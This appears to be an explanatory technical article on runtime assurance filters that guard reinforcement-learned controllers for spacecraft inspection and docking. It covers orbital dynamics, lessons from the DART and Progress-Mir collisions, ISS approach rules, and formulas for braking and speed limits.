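# Runtime assurance for reinforcement-learned spacecraft inspection and docking

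## Inspecting and docking with a learned controller, and the filter that guards it

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a controller safe while it operates. A separate, simpler program between the controller and the machine checks every command, passes the safe ones and changes the unsafe ones. Engineers use RTA when they cannot fully verify the controller in advance, as with a neural network that has learned by trial and error to fly one spacecraft around another.

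Most of the research on that case comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its university and industry partners. It covers two tasks, inspection and docking. In inspection, a small spacecraft flies around another object until its camera has covered the object's whole surface. In docking, it approaches the object and makes contact slowly enough to avoid damage. Researchers call the object the chief and the small spacecraft the deputy.

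### Why operators want autonomy at close range

Most satellites work until their fuel runs out, and no spacecraft visits them afterwards. According to ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026), the agency and its industrial partners are working towards spacecraft that meet, dock, refuel and repair one another, then go on to new missions. Inspection usually has to come first. Van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023) that an operator may need to characterise a piece of debris, inspect a dead satellite before anyone tries to refuel it, or check the condition of a structure being assembled in orbit.

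Operators have traditionally flown inspection and docking manoeuvres with classical control methods under constant human supervision. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, argue that this approach becomes difficult or even impossible as the tasks grow more complex. Operators on the ground also cannot see the spacecraft and have only the telemetry it sends down. With more autonomy on board, a few operators could supervise many satellites.

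Servicing missions are now flying, with mixed results. The Mission Robotic Vehicle, which carries a robotic servicing payload with NASA support, lifted off on 21 July 2026 (NASA, 2026). The agency's SSPICY inspection mission followed on 1 October (Friesen, 2026, *NASA’s SSPICY Mission to Demonstrate In-Space Inspection Technologies*). It ended about a month later, and the partners concluded that they could not recover the spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*). Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributed the loss to a glitch in the fault protection system, which is supposed to put the spacecraft into a safe condition when something breaks.

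### What a learned policy is

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. At each timestep of training, a neural network receives an observation from a simulator, a short list of numbers such as the deputy's position and velocity, and returns an action, here a thrust along each of three axes. The simulator then moves the deputy and issues a reward, a number that is higher for better results. An episode is one attempt, from a random starting point to success, failure or the time limit. The policy is the mapping from observation to action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward over a whole episode. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs trained each of their policies for five million timesteps, or at least 4,000 episodes of the inspection task.

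Two training algorithms are common in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict future reward, makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than predicted, and caps the size of each update so that one bad batch of experience cannot ruin a good policy. PPO learns only from actions chosen by the current policy, but soft actor-critic (SAC) is "off-policy", which means it can also learn from other actions.

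Learned controllers are attractive for spacecraft partly because nearly all the calculation takes place on the ground during training, and the network that flies is small. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train docking policies with two hidden layers of 64 units each, or about 4,800 weights. A network of that size runs easily on a modest processor. Van Wijk and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where engineers compressed the large decision table behind an airborne collision avoidance system into a neural network that needs a thousandth of the storage.

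Spacecraft designers tend to prefer thrusters that are either fully on or fully off, but reinforcement learning usually lets a policy choose any thrust within a range. Such a policy almost never chooses exactly zero, so it burns a little fuel at nearly every step. Hamilton and colleagues found that a small set of fixed thrust levels worked best for inspection, where the deputy mostly coasts. Continuous thrust worked better for docking because the final approach needs constant small corrections.

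### Why testing cannot vouch for it

Running a policy many times and counting the failures can take an impractical amount of testing if the acceptable failure rate is very low. Commercial aviation accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a single failure. That standard applies to airliners, not small satellites, but research practice falls far short of it. In the 2022 docking study, the researchers ran each finished policy 100 times. Even if a policy succeeded in all 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be nearly 3%.

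Simulation allows many more runs, but the result then depends on the simulator, and policies that do well in simulation sometimes do badly on real hardware. Training also starts from random weights and random actions, so two runs that differ only in the random seed can produce one policy that docks reliably and another that does not. Hamilton and colleagues therefore trained ten policies for every configuration. This makes for a fairer assessment of the training method but is little help in judging the one policy that an operator would put on board.

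Reading the network's weights does not help much, because nothing in them corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near the chief". Some properties of neural networks can be proved mathematically, but according to the 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

### The control loop with the filter

Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the network to something smaller. In an ordinary control loop the controller's command goes straight to the actuators. With RTA it makes one stop on the way:

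```
state --> policy --> requested thrust --> filter --> actual thrust --> thrusters
  ^                                         ^                             |
  |                                         |                             |
  +-------------- new state ----------------+-----------------------------+
```

The policy is the primary controller, which performs the task and does not need to be trusted. The filter receives the current state and the requested thrust, usually written u_des for "desired", and outputs the actual thrust, u_act. Its first priority is to keep the spacecraft within its safety limits, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the request. Some filters do this by switching to a backup controller, and others by computing the nearest safe command.

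The filter has to step in while some available command can still prevent a violation, so checking whether the deputy is breaking a limit now is not enough. For example, a 12 kg deputy with 1 N of thrust, 20 m from the chief and closing at 5 m/s, has not yet collided, but it needs 150 m to stop at full braking.

The filter does not depend on how the policy arrived at its request, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without verifying the filter again. The primary controller can even be a person. The 2021 tutorial opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Spacecraft have long had a cruder safeguard called "safe mode", in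 which a satellite with a fault stops its work, turns its panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground. An RTA filter should be less drastic and let the mission continue.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a human operator supervises the controller without approving each thrust. The operator chooses among policies with different priorities, such as saving fuel, sets the limits that the filter enforces, and can override everything with scripted commands.

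The tutorial warns that although RTA adds confidence, designers still need some confidence in the primary controller. It also warns that the guarantee is proved for a mathematical model of the spacecraft, so it does not hold where the real spacecraft differs significantly from the model.

### Hill's frame and the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations

For nearly all the work on these two tasks that model is the same. It uses Hill's frame, a set of coordinates with its origin at the chief. The x axis points away from the Earth, y points along the chief's direction of flight, and z is perpendicular to the plane of the orbit. The frame turns with the chief, once per revolution, and this turning is what makes motion in it look strange. Within it, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations give the deputy's acceleration:

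```
x'' =  3n²x + 2n y' + Fx/m
y'' =       - 2n x' + Fy/m
z'' = - n²z         + Fz/m
```

One prime marks a velocity and two mark an acceleration. F is the thrust along each axis, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the mean motion, the angle the chief travels through each second.

The term 3n²x depends on the deputy's height relative to the chief. Above the chief, gravity is slightly weaker and the outward pull of the rotating frame slightly stronger, so the deputy accelerates further up. Below the chief, the imbalance reverses and the deputy accelerates further down. The terms 2ny' and −2nx' are the Coriolis effect, which turns motion along one axis into acceleration along the other. For example, a deputy moving upward accelerates backward. The term −n²z acts like a spring, pulling the deputy back towards the orbital plane. This sideways motion is independent of motion in the other two directions.

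AFRL's studies mostly use n = 0.001027 radians per second, which corresponds to a period of about 6,118 seconds (an hour and 42 minutes) and an altitude of roughly 850 km. The deputy is a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, with a mass of 12 kg and up to 1 N of thrust per axis. Full thrust along one axis accelerates it at 0.083 m/s². At 100 m above the chief, the 3n²x term is only 0.0003 m/s², about 260 times smaller. The thrusters can easily overcome natural motion over short periods, but natural motion still matters because it acts continuously.

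When the thrusters are off, the equations have an exact solution, which Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, use to predict where a deputy without power would drift. With a subscript 0 for starting values:

```
x(t) = (4 - 3 cos nt) x0 + (sin nt / n) x0' + (2/n)(1 - cos nt) y0'
y(t) = 6 (sin nt - nt) x0 + y0 - (2/n)(1 - cos nt) x0' + ((4 sin nt - 3nt)/n) y0'
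z(t) = z0 cos nt + (z0'/n) sin nt
```

If the deputy is at rest 100 m directly above the chief when its thrusters fail, only the terms with x0 remain. After 500 seconds the deputy has risen by only 39 m and slipped 13 m backward. Half a revolution after the failure, it is 700 m above the chief and 1.9 km behind. After a full revolution, nt equals 2π and the cosine is back to 1, so the height is again 100 m, but y = −12π × 100 m, or about 3.77 km behind. The deputy falls behind because, when its thrusters failed, it was at the lowest point of a slightly larger orbit than the chief's, and a larger orbit takes longer to complete.

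A deputy that starts at rest 100 m ahead of the chief stays there indefinitely. One that starts at rest 100 m to the side moves back toward the orbital plane and hits the chief at roughly 0.1 m/s within a quarter of a revolution, about 25 minutes. If the deputy 100 m above the chief had instead started out moving backward at 2n × 100 m, or 0.21 m/s, the drift would cancel and it would circle the chief on a closed natural motion orbit without using fuel.

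These examples largely explain why the equations became the standard testbed. The equations are linear, so a simulator can run millions of timesteps with little computation. Acceleration depends linearly on thrust, which suits the optimization that many filters perform. The equations also have an exact solution, so a filter can predict the deputy's motion without numerical simulation. The problem is still not trivial, because an error of 1 mm/s in speed along the orbit moves the deputy about 18 m per revolution, and the shift grows with every revolution until something corrects it.

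This model assumes that the chief's orbit is circular and that the distance between the spacecraft is small compared with the orbit's radius, which is reasonable at a few hundred metres. It also assumes that no other forces, such as air drag or the effect of the Earth's bulge, act on either spacecraft. The basic versions of both tasks also model each spacecraft's motion as that of a point and leave out the deputy's orientation. They assume that its thrusters can push along any axis at any time and that its camera always faces the chief.

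### The two standard tasks

In the docking task of the 2022 study, the deputy starts at rest between 100 and 150 m from the chief. It succeeds if it comes within a docking radius of 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s; a faster arrival counts as a crash. The task includes no contact mechanism or port alignment, so "docking" means a slow arrival. The 2024 study reduced the radius to 10 m and let the deputy start in motion. Both versions have a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches. In the 2024 version, it falls from about 0.39 m/s at 100 m to 0.2 m/s at the docking radius.

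The inspection task comes from van Wijk and colleagues. The chief is a sphere with points spread evenly over its surface, 99 of them in the 2024 study. A point counts as inspected once it is both in the camera's view and in sunlight. The simulator tests for sunlight by tracing a line from the point towards the Sun to see whether the sphere blocks it. Hill's frame turns with the orbit, so the Sun appears to circle the chief once per orbit. The policy therefore has to bring the deputy to each part of the surface while that part is lit.

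The main settings in the 2024 study by Hamilton and colleagues were:

| | Docking | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 100 to 150 m | 50 to 100 m |
| Starting speed | up to 80% of the local speed limit | up to 0.3 m/s |
| Success | within 10 m at 0.2 m/s or less | all 99 points |
| Crash | within 10 m at more than 0.2 m/s | within 15 m |
| Outer boundary | 800 m | 800 m |
| Time between commands | 1 s | 10 s |
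| Time limit | 2,000 steps | 1,223 steps (3.4 hours) |
| Numbers in the observation | 8 | 11 |

The observation always includes position and velocity. For docking, it also includes the current speed and speed limit. For inspection, it also includes the Sun's angle, the number of points inspected so far, and the direction to a cluster of uninspected points.

Both tasks measure fuel use as delta-v, the accumulated change in velocity that the thrusters produce. Van Wijk and colleagues found that too high a penalty on delta-v led policies to end the episode as fast as they could to stop losing reward, while too low a penalty had almost no effect on fuel use. They settled on a penalty that starts small and grows once the policy inspects more than 90% of the points. Their final policies inspected 98.82% of the points, averaged over the middle half of the results from ten random seeds.

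The rewards also show why even a policy that trains well needs a safety filter. In the inspection task, each new point inspected adds 0.1 and a collision subtracts 1, so ten new points offset a crash. In the docking task, exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s for ten seconds subtracts 0.1, a tenth of the bonus for docking. A policy will therefore sometimes get the most reward by behaving unsafely. The time between commands makes this worse, because a single full-thrust command in the inspection task changes the speed along one axis by 0.83 m/s, four times the docking limit. From 50 m out, such a command towards the chief would cause a collision in under a minute.

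The task is a crude model of real inspection. *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) criticizes it for reducing the target to a uniform shape and treating lighting as pure geometry. Real satellites have panels and antennas that cast shadows, and metal surfaces that dazzle a camera. Van Wijk and colleagues had already partly addressed lighting with a second model that rejects points that are too bright or too dark, but their target was still a sphere. These simplifications matter more for claims about how well a policy inspects than for research on filters, because the rules about collision and speed do not depend on what the surface looks like.

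### Shared environments and the STARS programme

Small changes to a reward or to the available actions can make a learning task far easier or harder, so results from groups with different setups are hard to compare. Aerospace had no standard set of training environments, and many existing ones had no safety limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (Ravaioli et al., 2022) introduced benchmarks for simple air and space problems in two and three dimensions, including spacecraft docking. They come with safety constraints, a software interface for RTA filters, standard performance measures and initial baseline solutions.

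Much of the later work was part of AFRL's three-year programme Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). The programme aimed to train neural networks that control several satellites, develop RTA that prevents hazards without abandoning the mission, design an interface through which operators can direct the system, and build a laboratory for testing all of it together. Five parts of AFRL worked on it, along with companies such as Parallax Advanced Research and Verus Research and researchers at Texas A&M, Stanford and Georgia Tech. AFRL's factsheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* explains the need for such RTA by saying that "AI is brittle", and adds that one mistake on a satellite could destroy billions of dollars of economic value.

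The STARS team worked on a hypothetical mission and evaluated the policies and filters in simulation and in ground laboratories. It postponed studies of how well operators work with the interface. The filter eventually enforced 14 safety constraints at once, covering power and temperature as well as motion. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the team first drew its constraints from a risk-based hazard analysis. Their intent stayed largely the same throughout the programme, but their exact formal meaning changed with the filter and the task.

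## Deriving the safety rules from past accidents and crewed-station practice

A filter can only enforce the limits it is given. For spacecraft that fly close together, those limits come from past accidents, the rules for visiting crewed stations, and hazard analysis, in which engineers work out on paper what could go wrong. Two collisions are especially useful because in both, the approaching spacecraft was moving much faster than its controller knew.

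### DART, 2005

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft was supposed to approach a working satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre near it without help from the ground. It launched on 15 April 2005 and hit the satellite less than 11 hours later. The full investigation report contains export-controlled information, so the public account is NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

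DART's software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed and compared it with measurements, which at first came from GPS. If the two differed too much, the software reset the estimate to the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so every reset reintroduced the error, and the software reset the estimate about once every three minutes for the whole mission.

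Several mistakes had to combine for this to happen. The team had never implemented a fix for the known velocity fault. Its simulations assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly, so they could not reveal the problem. A late change also made the software give too much weight to its own estimate, and the investigators found that the original setting would have broken the cycle of resets. The navigation system was supposed to tolerate a velocity error of 2 m/s.

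DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary. Ground staff saw that it was using far too much fuel as it left its waiting orbit, about 40 km behind the satellite, but DART could not receive commands.

At close range a laser sensor should have taken over from GPS. Between 500 and 200 m it measured only the direction to the satellite, and inside 200 m it could also measure distance. The software would switch to distance measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so although it could aim at the satellite more and more accurately, it could not measure the distance to it.

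DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before impact. It relied on the same navigation data as the guidance system and did not prevent the collision. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. Nearly four minutes later, its onboard systems indicated that it was low on fuel, and it left. The satellite survived and went back into service.

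A speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft nears its target, like the one in AFRL's docking task, would not have prevented DART's collision. At the 130 m shown by DART's navigation data, that limit would be about 0.45 m/s, and a filter using the same data would have detected no violation. The true speed was more than seven times the 0.2 m/s that the task allows on arrival. Any other position or speed rule checked against the same data would have failed in the same way.

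A fuel rule would have had a better chance of working, because a spacecraft can track its fuel without knowing where the other spacecraft is. DART's low-fuel limit tripped too late, but a rule that compared fuel use with the plan at each stage could have stopped the approach while DART was still many kilometres away. A time limit on approaching without a distance measurement might also have worked. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft have collision avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also criticized the earlier failure analysis for considering only what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, not if it worked badly.

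### Progress and Mir, 1997

Progress, an uncrewed Russian supply ship weighing about seven tonnes, normally docked with the Mir space station automatically, using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. Kurs had become too expensive for Russia, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, so the Russians began using a manual system called Toru, in which a cosmonaut on Mir steered the ship while watching video from its camera.

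A first long-range test on 4 March 1997 nearly ended in a collision. The human-factors analysis *Collision in Space* describes how the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, got no picture on his screen and had to steer by what the crew could see through the windows. The ship missed the station by somewhere between 30 and 200 m. One possible explanation was that the radar had interfered with the video, so ground controllers switched it off for the repeat test on 25 June. That left Tsibliyev with no direct measurement of distance or closing speed.

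He took control at 6 km, with the ship closing at 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5 m/s. Controllers had also told him to save fuel. He had to judge speed from how quickly the station grew on his screen, and he later told NASA that the station looked very similar to the clouds below it. About 250 m out, a minute before impact, he realised that the ship was moving too fast and began to brake continuously. It hit at about 3 m/s and punctured the Spektr module. The crew had about 28 minutes to seal off the module before they would have had to abandon Mir, and they did it in 11. SpaceNews reported that the station lost about half its power.

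RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, mainly blamed the commander for braking late and failing to cancel the ship's sideways motion. But in *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (Cowing, 1997), Energia's Valery Ryumin accepted that the test had not used all the available instruments for monitoring the approach. He also said that successful simulations beforehand had evidently not been enough.

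American practice already included a simple guide to approach speed, which was to close no more than 0.1% of the remaining distance each second. That allows 6 m/s at 6 km, so Progress was slightly too fast when Tsibliyev took over. At 250 m it allows 0.25 m/s, but Progress averaged about 4 m/s from there to the station. Following the guide exactly from 6 km to 250 m would take 53 minutes, whereas Tsibliyev's whole manual flight lasted about 16 minutes. *Collision in Space* calls the guide very conservative and notes that trained operators can handle higher speeds. AFRL's docking limit is a looser rule of the same kind, allowing 0.39 m/s at 100 m, compared with 0.1 m/s under the guide.

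With the radar off, neither a person nor a filter could have applied such a rule reliably. But missing data are easier to handle than wrong data like DART's, because the gap is obvious. Russian flight rules already required crews to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than 1 km from the station. If controllers had treated the radar they switched off as a failed one, the test would not have gone ahead.

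Intervening is not enough if the response is wrong. Simulations after the accident showed that many other manoeuvres, or no manoeuvre at all, would have avoided the collision.

### The zones around the International Space Station

According to NASA slides, the rules for visiting the International Space Station date to the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed building resupply ships for it. The rules drew on earlier programmes and flight experience. They introduced the approach ellipsoid, a zone around the station that leaves partners some freedom in designing their vehicles.

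The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* gives the ellipsoid's size as 4 by 2 km and describes a smaller "keep out sphere" inside it as 200 m wide. The 200 m is more likely the radius, because the station is about 109 m across and a sphere 200 m wide would extend only about 45 m beyond each end.

The zones divide an approach into stages. A visiting vehicle needs permission to enter the ellipsoid, and again to enter the sphere. Inside the sphere, it follows a narrow corridor to the docking port and stops at agreed hold points, where controllers check its position and equipment before letting it continue. If it strays from the corridor or loses a sensor it needs, it backs away. Planners also choose the earlier part of the path so that a vehicle with dead thrusters would drift clear of the station (a passive abort).

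NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) covers newly designed vehicles, but not the Shuttle, Soyuz or Progress. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) sets separate requirements for commercial crew vehicles.

AFRL's tasks are much smaller in scale, and even the start of a docking run would be well inside a keep-out sphere of 200 m radius. AFRL's limits on distance, speed and drift closely resemble the station's rules, but they have no equivalent of the hold point, where the vehicle must show that its navigation is working before moving closer.

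### From hazards to requirements

Rules based on past accidents come too late to prevent the first accident of each kind. In October 1994, less than three years before the Mir accident, James Oberg of NASA's Johnson Space Center reviewed a Russian report on the hazards of a station module. He thought it dealt inadequately with collisions during docking, as he recounts in *Oberg 1994 Memo Warns NASA of Mir Collision/Depressurization Hazard*.

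AFRL's requirements start from a risk-based hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, judge how likely and serious each hazard is, and write requirements for the ones that matter. Hobbs, Collins and Feron did this for automatic spacecraft manoeuvring in 2021. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the hazards that an autonomous spacecraft must avoid: collisions, running out of fuel, structural damage, overheating and similar problems, and loss of control.

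In their account of the STARS programme, Hobbs and colleagues list eleven requirements for the deputy. Grouped by hazard, they are:

| Hazard | What the deputy must do |
|---|---|
| Collision | Keep clear of the chief and other deputies; slow down near the chief; avoid high speed along any axis; drift clear of the chief if its thrusters fail |
| Leaving the work area | Stay within a set distance of the chief |
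| Damage to equipment | Keep sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun; keep components from getting too hot or too cold; avoid turning fast |
| Loss of power or contact | Point so that it can generate enough power; point so that it can communicate with a ground station |
| Running out of fuel | Stay within a total fuel limit |

The fuel limit might have caught DART's problem, and the speed rules describe what went wrong at Mir. But none of the eleven rules requires accurate estimates of the deputy's position and speed, and the lack of such estimates was central to both accidents.

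### Writing a requirement as a formula

Some of these requirements, as written in English, are too vague for a computer to check. The deputy must not travel "too far" from the chief or manoeuvre "aggressively", and it must be able to drift safely for "an extended time period". *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) makes the same point about space robotics in general and proposes reusable templates written in logic.

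AFRL used past-time linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary true-or-false statements. H means "at every step so far", and S means "since". The collision requirement shows how this works. These lines are a simplified illustration, not AFRL's own formulas:

```
Hazard:        the deputy hits the chief
Requirement:   the deputy shall not collide with the chief
Rule on state: H( distance > 15 m )
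Rule on RTA:   H( (not clear S danger) -> backup )
```

The third line replaces "collide" with a measurable distance, here the crash radius from AFRL's inspection task. The fourth line specifies when the filter acts. "Danger" is true at any step where the policy's command would lead to a collision, and "clear" is true once control can safely return to the policy. The formula therefore requires the backup controller to be in charge whenever there has been danger and the situation has not become clear since.

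Suppose danger appears at step 3 and the all-clear comes at step 6. The formula requires the backup controller to run at steps 3, 4 and 5. An English sentence such as "the backup shall take over when there is danger" leaves unclear whether the backup may hand back control at step 4. Formulas about the past are also convenient on board, because the computer can check them at every step from what has already happened.

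Hobbs, Davis, Wagner and Feron applied formal methods of this kind to a whole collision avoidance system in *Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements*. They argued that engineers had previously designed and verified such systems ad hoc for each application. Their work produced the first general RTA architecture for spacecraft to be formally specified and analysed.

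Formal logic makes a requirement precise, but checking the requirement can still give the wrong result if the inputs are wrong. DART's computer would have evaluated the rule "distance > 15 m" as true at the moment of impact because its distance estimate was wrong.

### What the motion limits leave out

Systems-theoretic process analysis, a form of hazard analysis, can find such gaps because it examines the signals between the parts of a system as well as the parts themselves. For each signal, analysts ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, arrives in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

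In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systems theoretic process analysis of a neural network controller with an RTA filter. They analyzed a proposed aircraft test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another while a filter kept it from colliding or leaving the test range. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

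The analysis found many requirements unrelated to how the aircraft moves. The lead aircraft regularly reports its position to the other, and a report could be wrong or fail to arrive. The analysts therefore required both aircraft to check that each value is reasonable, and the sender to mark bad values as invalid. If the uncertainty grows too large, the receiving aircraft must follow a contingency plan. A similar requirement on DART could have ended the approach after the first few navigation resets. On Progress, it would have applied as soon as controllers switched off the radar.

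Another requirement is to check that the aircraft starts the test far enough from the other aircraft and from the edge of the range for the filter to protect it. The analysts decided to make this check before the settings reach the filter, and to warn the pilot at once if the limits are not feasible.

If the filter cannot produce a safe command, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. The analysts also wanted designers to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms, since no filter will be perfect. The pilot must know which limits the filter does not enforce. In this test, those included some desirable but optional limits, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash.

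Most of these requirements would carry over to spacecraft, but the safety pilot would not. The deputy has nobody on board to take over, and ground staff may be out of contact or, as with DART, unable to send commands. The spacecraft must therefore be able to carry out the contingency plan by itself, even when its position is uncertain.

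## Turning the rules into formulas a computer can check

A filter checks a safety rule by calculating a number from the deputy's state (its position and velocity). The deputy satisfies the rule if the number is zero or more. For the collision rule, the obvious number is the distance to the chief minus the smallest distance allowed. This number shows whether the deputy is safe now, but not whether it can stay safe.

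### Allowable states and safe states

In the 2023 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues give each spacecraft a collision radius of 5 m, so two spacecraft collide when their centres are 10 m apart. Suppose the deputy is 11 m from the chief and heading straight for it at 1 m/s. It still satisfies the distance rule, but a 12 kg deputy braking with 1 N of thrust needs 6 m to stop, and it has only 1 m. Even if it brakes immediately, it will reach the 10 m limit about a second later, still moving at 0.91 m/s.

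The researchers therefore define two sets of states. They write φ for a rule in its plain form and h for a version that takes the limits of the thrusters into account:

```
Allowable set:  states where φ1 ≥ 0, φ2 ≥ 0, ... for every rule
Safe set:       states where h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0, ... for every rule
```

The safe set lies inside the allowable set and must be control invariant. This means that from every state in it, some series of commands within the thrusters' limits keeps the deputy in the set from then on. The deputy at 11 m is in the allowable set but outside the safe set. With thrusters ten times as strong, it could stop in 0.6 m, so the same state would be safe.

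The words "from then on" are important because a check that looks only one timestep ahead can miss a coming collision. In the 2022 docking study, Hamilton and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which some command keeps the next state allowable. With one-second steps, a deputy 12 m from the chief and closing at 1 m/s would qualify because it would still be about 11 m away at the next step, even though it could not stop in time. This looser definition does no harm in that study's docking tasks, where the filter enforces only speed limits, but it would be dangerous for a collision rule.

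### Leaving room to brake

A deputy closing at speed v and braking at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. It must stop before it reaches the collision radius R, which gives the safe version of the rule:

```
distance - R  ≥  v² / (2a)
v             ≤  sqrt( 2a (distance - R) )

h = sqrt( 2 a_max (distance - R) ) + v_r  ≥  0
```

Here v_r is the radial velocity, the part of the deputy's velocity along the line from the chief, which excludes sideways motion. The formula adds v_r because it is negative when the deputy is approaching.

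The braking rate a_max has to be one that the deputy can always achieve, even when natural motion is pushing it the wrong way. Dunlap and colleagues start with the acceleration from full thrust and subtract the worst case of the orbital terms, using the study's largest distance (1,000 m) and its top speed along each axis (1 m/s):

```
a_max = u_max/m  -  3n² r_max  -  2n v_max
      = 0.0833   -  0.0032     -  0.0021    =  0.078 m/s²
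```

This is cautious, because the second term is almost zero near the chief, where collisions happen, but it gives up only about 6% of the braking power. With this value, the formula limits the deputy's closing speed to 0.40 m/s at 11 m. At 1 m/s, the deputy has to start braking 6.4 m outside the collision radius.

Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, use a different braking formula in simulations of a spacecraft that captures a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. If g is the remaining margin and g' its rate of change, their function is

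```
H = g + |g'| g' / (2a)
```

When the spacecraft is closing, g' is negative and the second term subtracts the braking distance, so H is the margin that would remain after a full stop. Applied to distance, H gives the same boundary as the square-root formula. It also works if the deputy is already inside the collision radius, where the other formula would need the square root of a negative number.

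### The speed limit near the chief

Braking alone would let the deputy approach fast and stop at the last moment. AFRL's second rule makes it slow down much earlier, which reduces the damage if something fails and gives the camera time to work:

```
speed  ≤  0.2 m/s + 2n × distance
```

The first number is the speed limit at zero distance. The slope, 2n, is about 0.002 per second, so the limit rises by 0.2 m/s for every 100 m of distance. The traditional guide for crewed docking limits speed to 0.1% of the remaining distance per second. Its slope is half as steep, and its limit falls to zero at zero distance.

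A slope of 2n is the smallest that lets the deputy coast around any closed natural motion orbit in the chief's orbital plane without relying on the extra 0.2 m/s. On such an orbit, the deputy is closest to the chief when it is directly above or below, and there its speed is exactly 2n times its distance from the chief. Orbits that also swing far out of the plane are faster and may need a steeper slope.

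The table compares the two rules, using the 2023 values, for a deputy flying straight at the chief:

| Distance from chief | Speed limit | Fastest speed from which it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.41 m/s | 3.75 m/s |
| 50 m | 0.30 m/s | 2.50 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.24 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| 11 m | 0.22 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.22 m/s | 0 |

At 50 m the speed limit is about eight times stricter than the braking rule. The braking rule is stricter only in the last 31 cm before the collision radius, but it is essential there because a deputy that obeyed only the speed limit could hit the chief at 0.22 m/s.

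The speed limit also sets a minimum time for the approach. A deputy that follows it exactly slows down as it gets closer, and the time from 100 m to 20 m is

```
t = (1/2n) × ln( 0.405 / 0.241 ) = 253 s
```

At the separate top speed of 1 m/s, the same 80 m would take 80 s.

Trained policies tend to break this rule more than any other. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained without a filter exceeded the speed limit in 4.2% of timesteps but came too close to the chief in only 0.14%. The speed limit in that study was much looser than the one above.

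### Whether the thrusters can enforce the speed limit

For a deputy flying inward at exactly the speed limit, the limit keeps falling, at a rate equal to the slope times the closing speed. The deputy has to brake at least that hard and also overcome natural motion. The 2023 study expresses this as a condition on thrust:

```
slope × √3 v_max  +  3n² d*   +  2n v_max  ≤  u_max/m
0.00356           +  0.00236  +  0.00205   ≤  0.0833
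```

When the deputy moves at the maximum speed v_max along all three axes at once, its total speed is √3 v_max, here 1.73 m/s. The speed limit reaches that value at distance d*, here 746 m. Beyond d*, the top-speed rules are stricter than the speed limit.

The left side adds up to 0.008 m/s², about a tenth of what the thrusters can provide. If the deputy is within the speed limit now, it can therefore always stay within it, so the plain rule needs no separate safe version. The condition is also cautious because its last term comes from the Coriolis effect, which acts at right angles to the deputy's velocity and so can turn the deputy but not speed it up.

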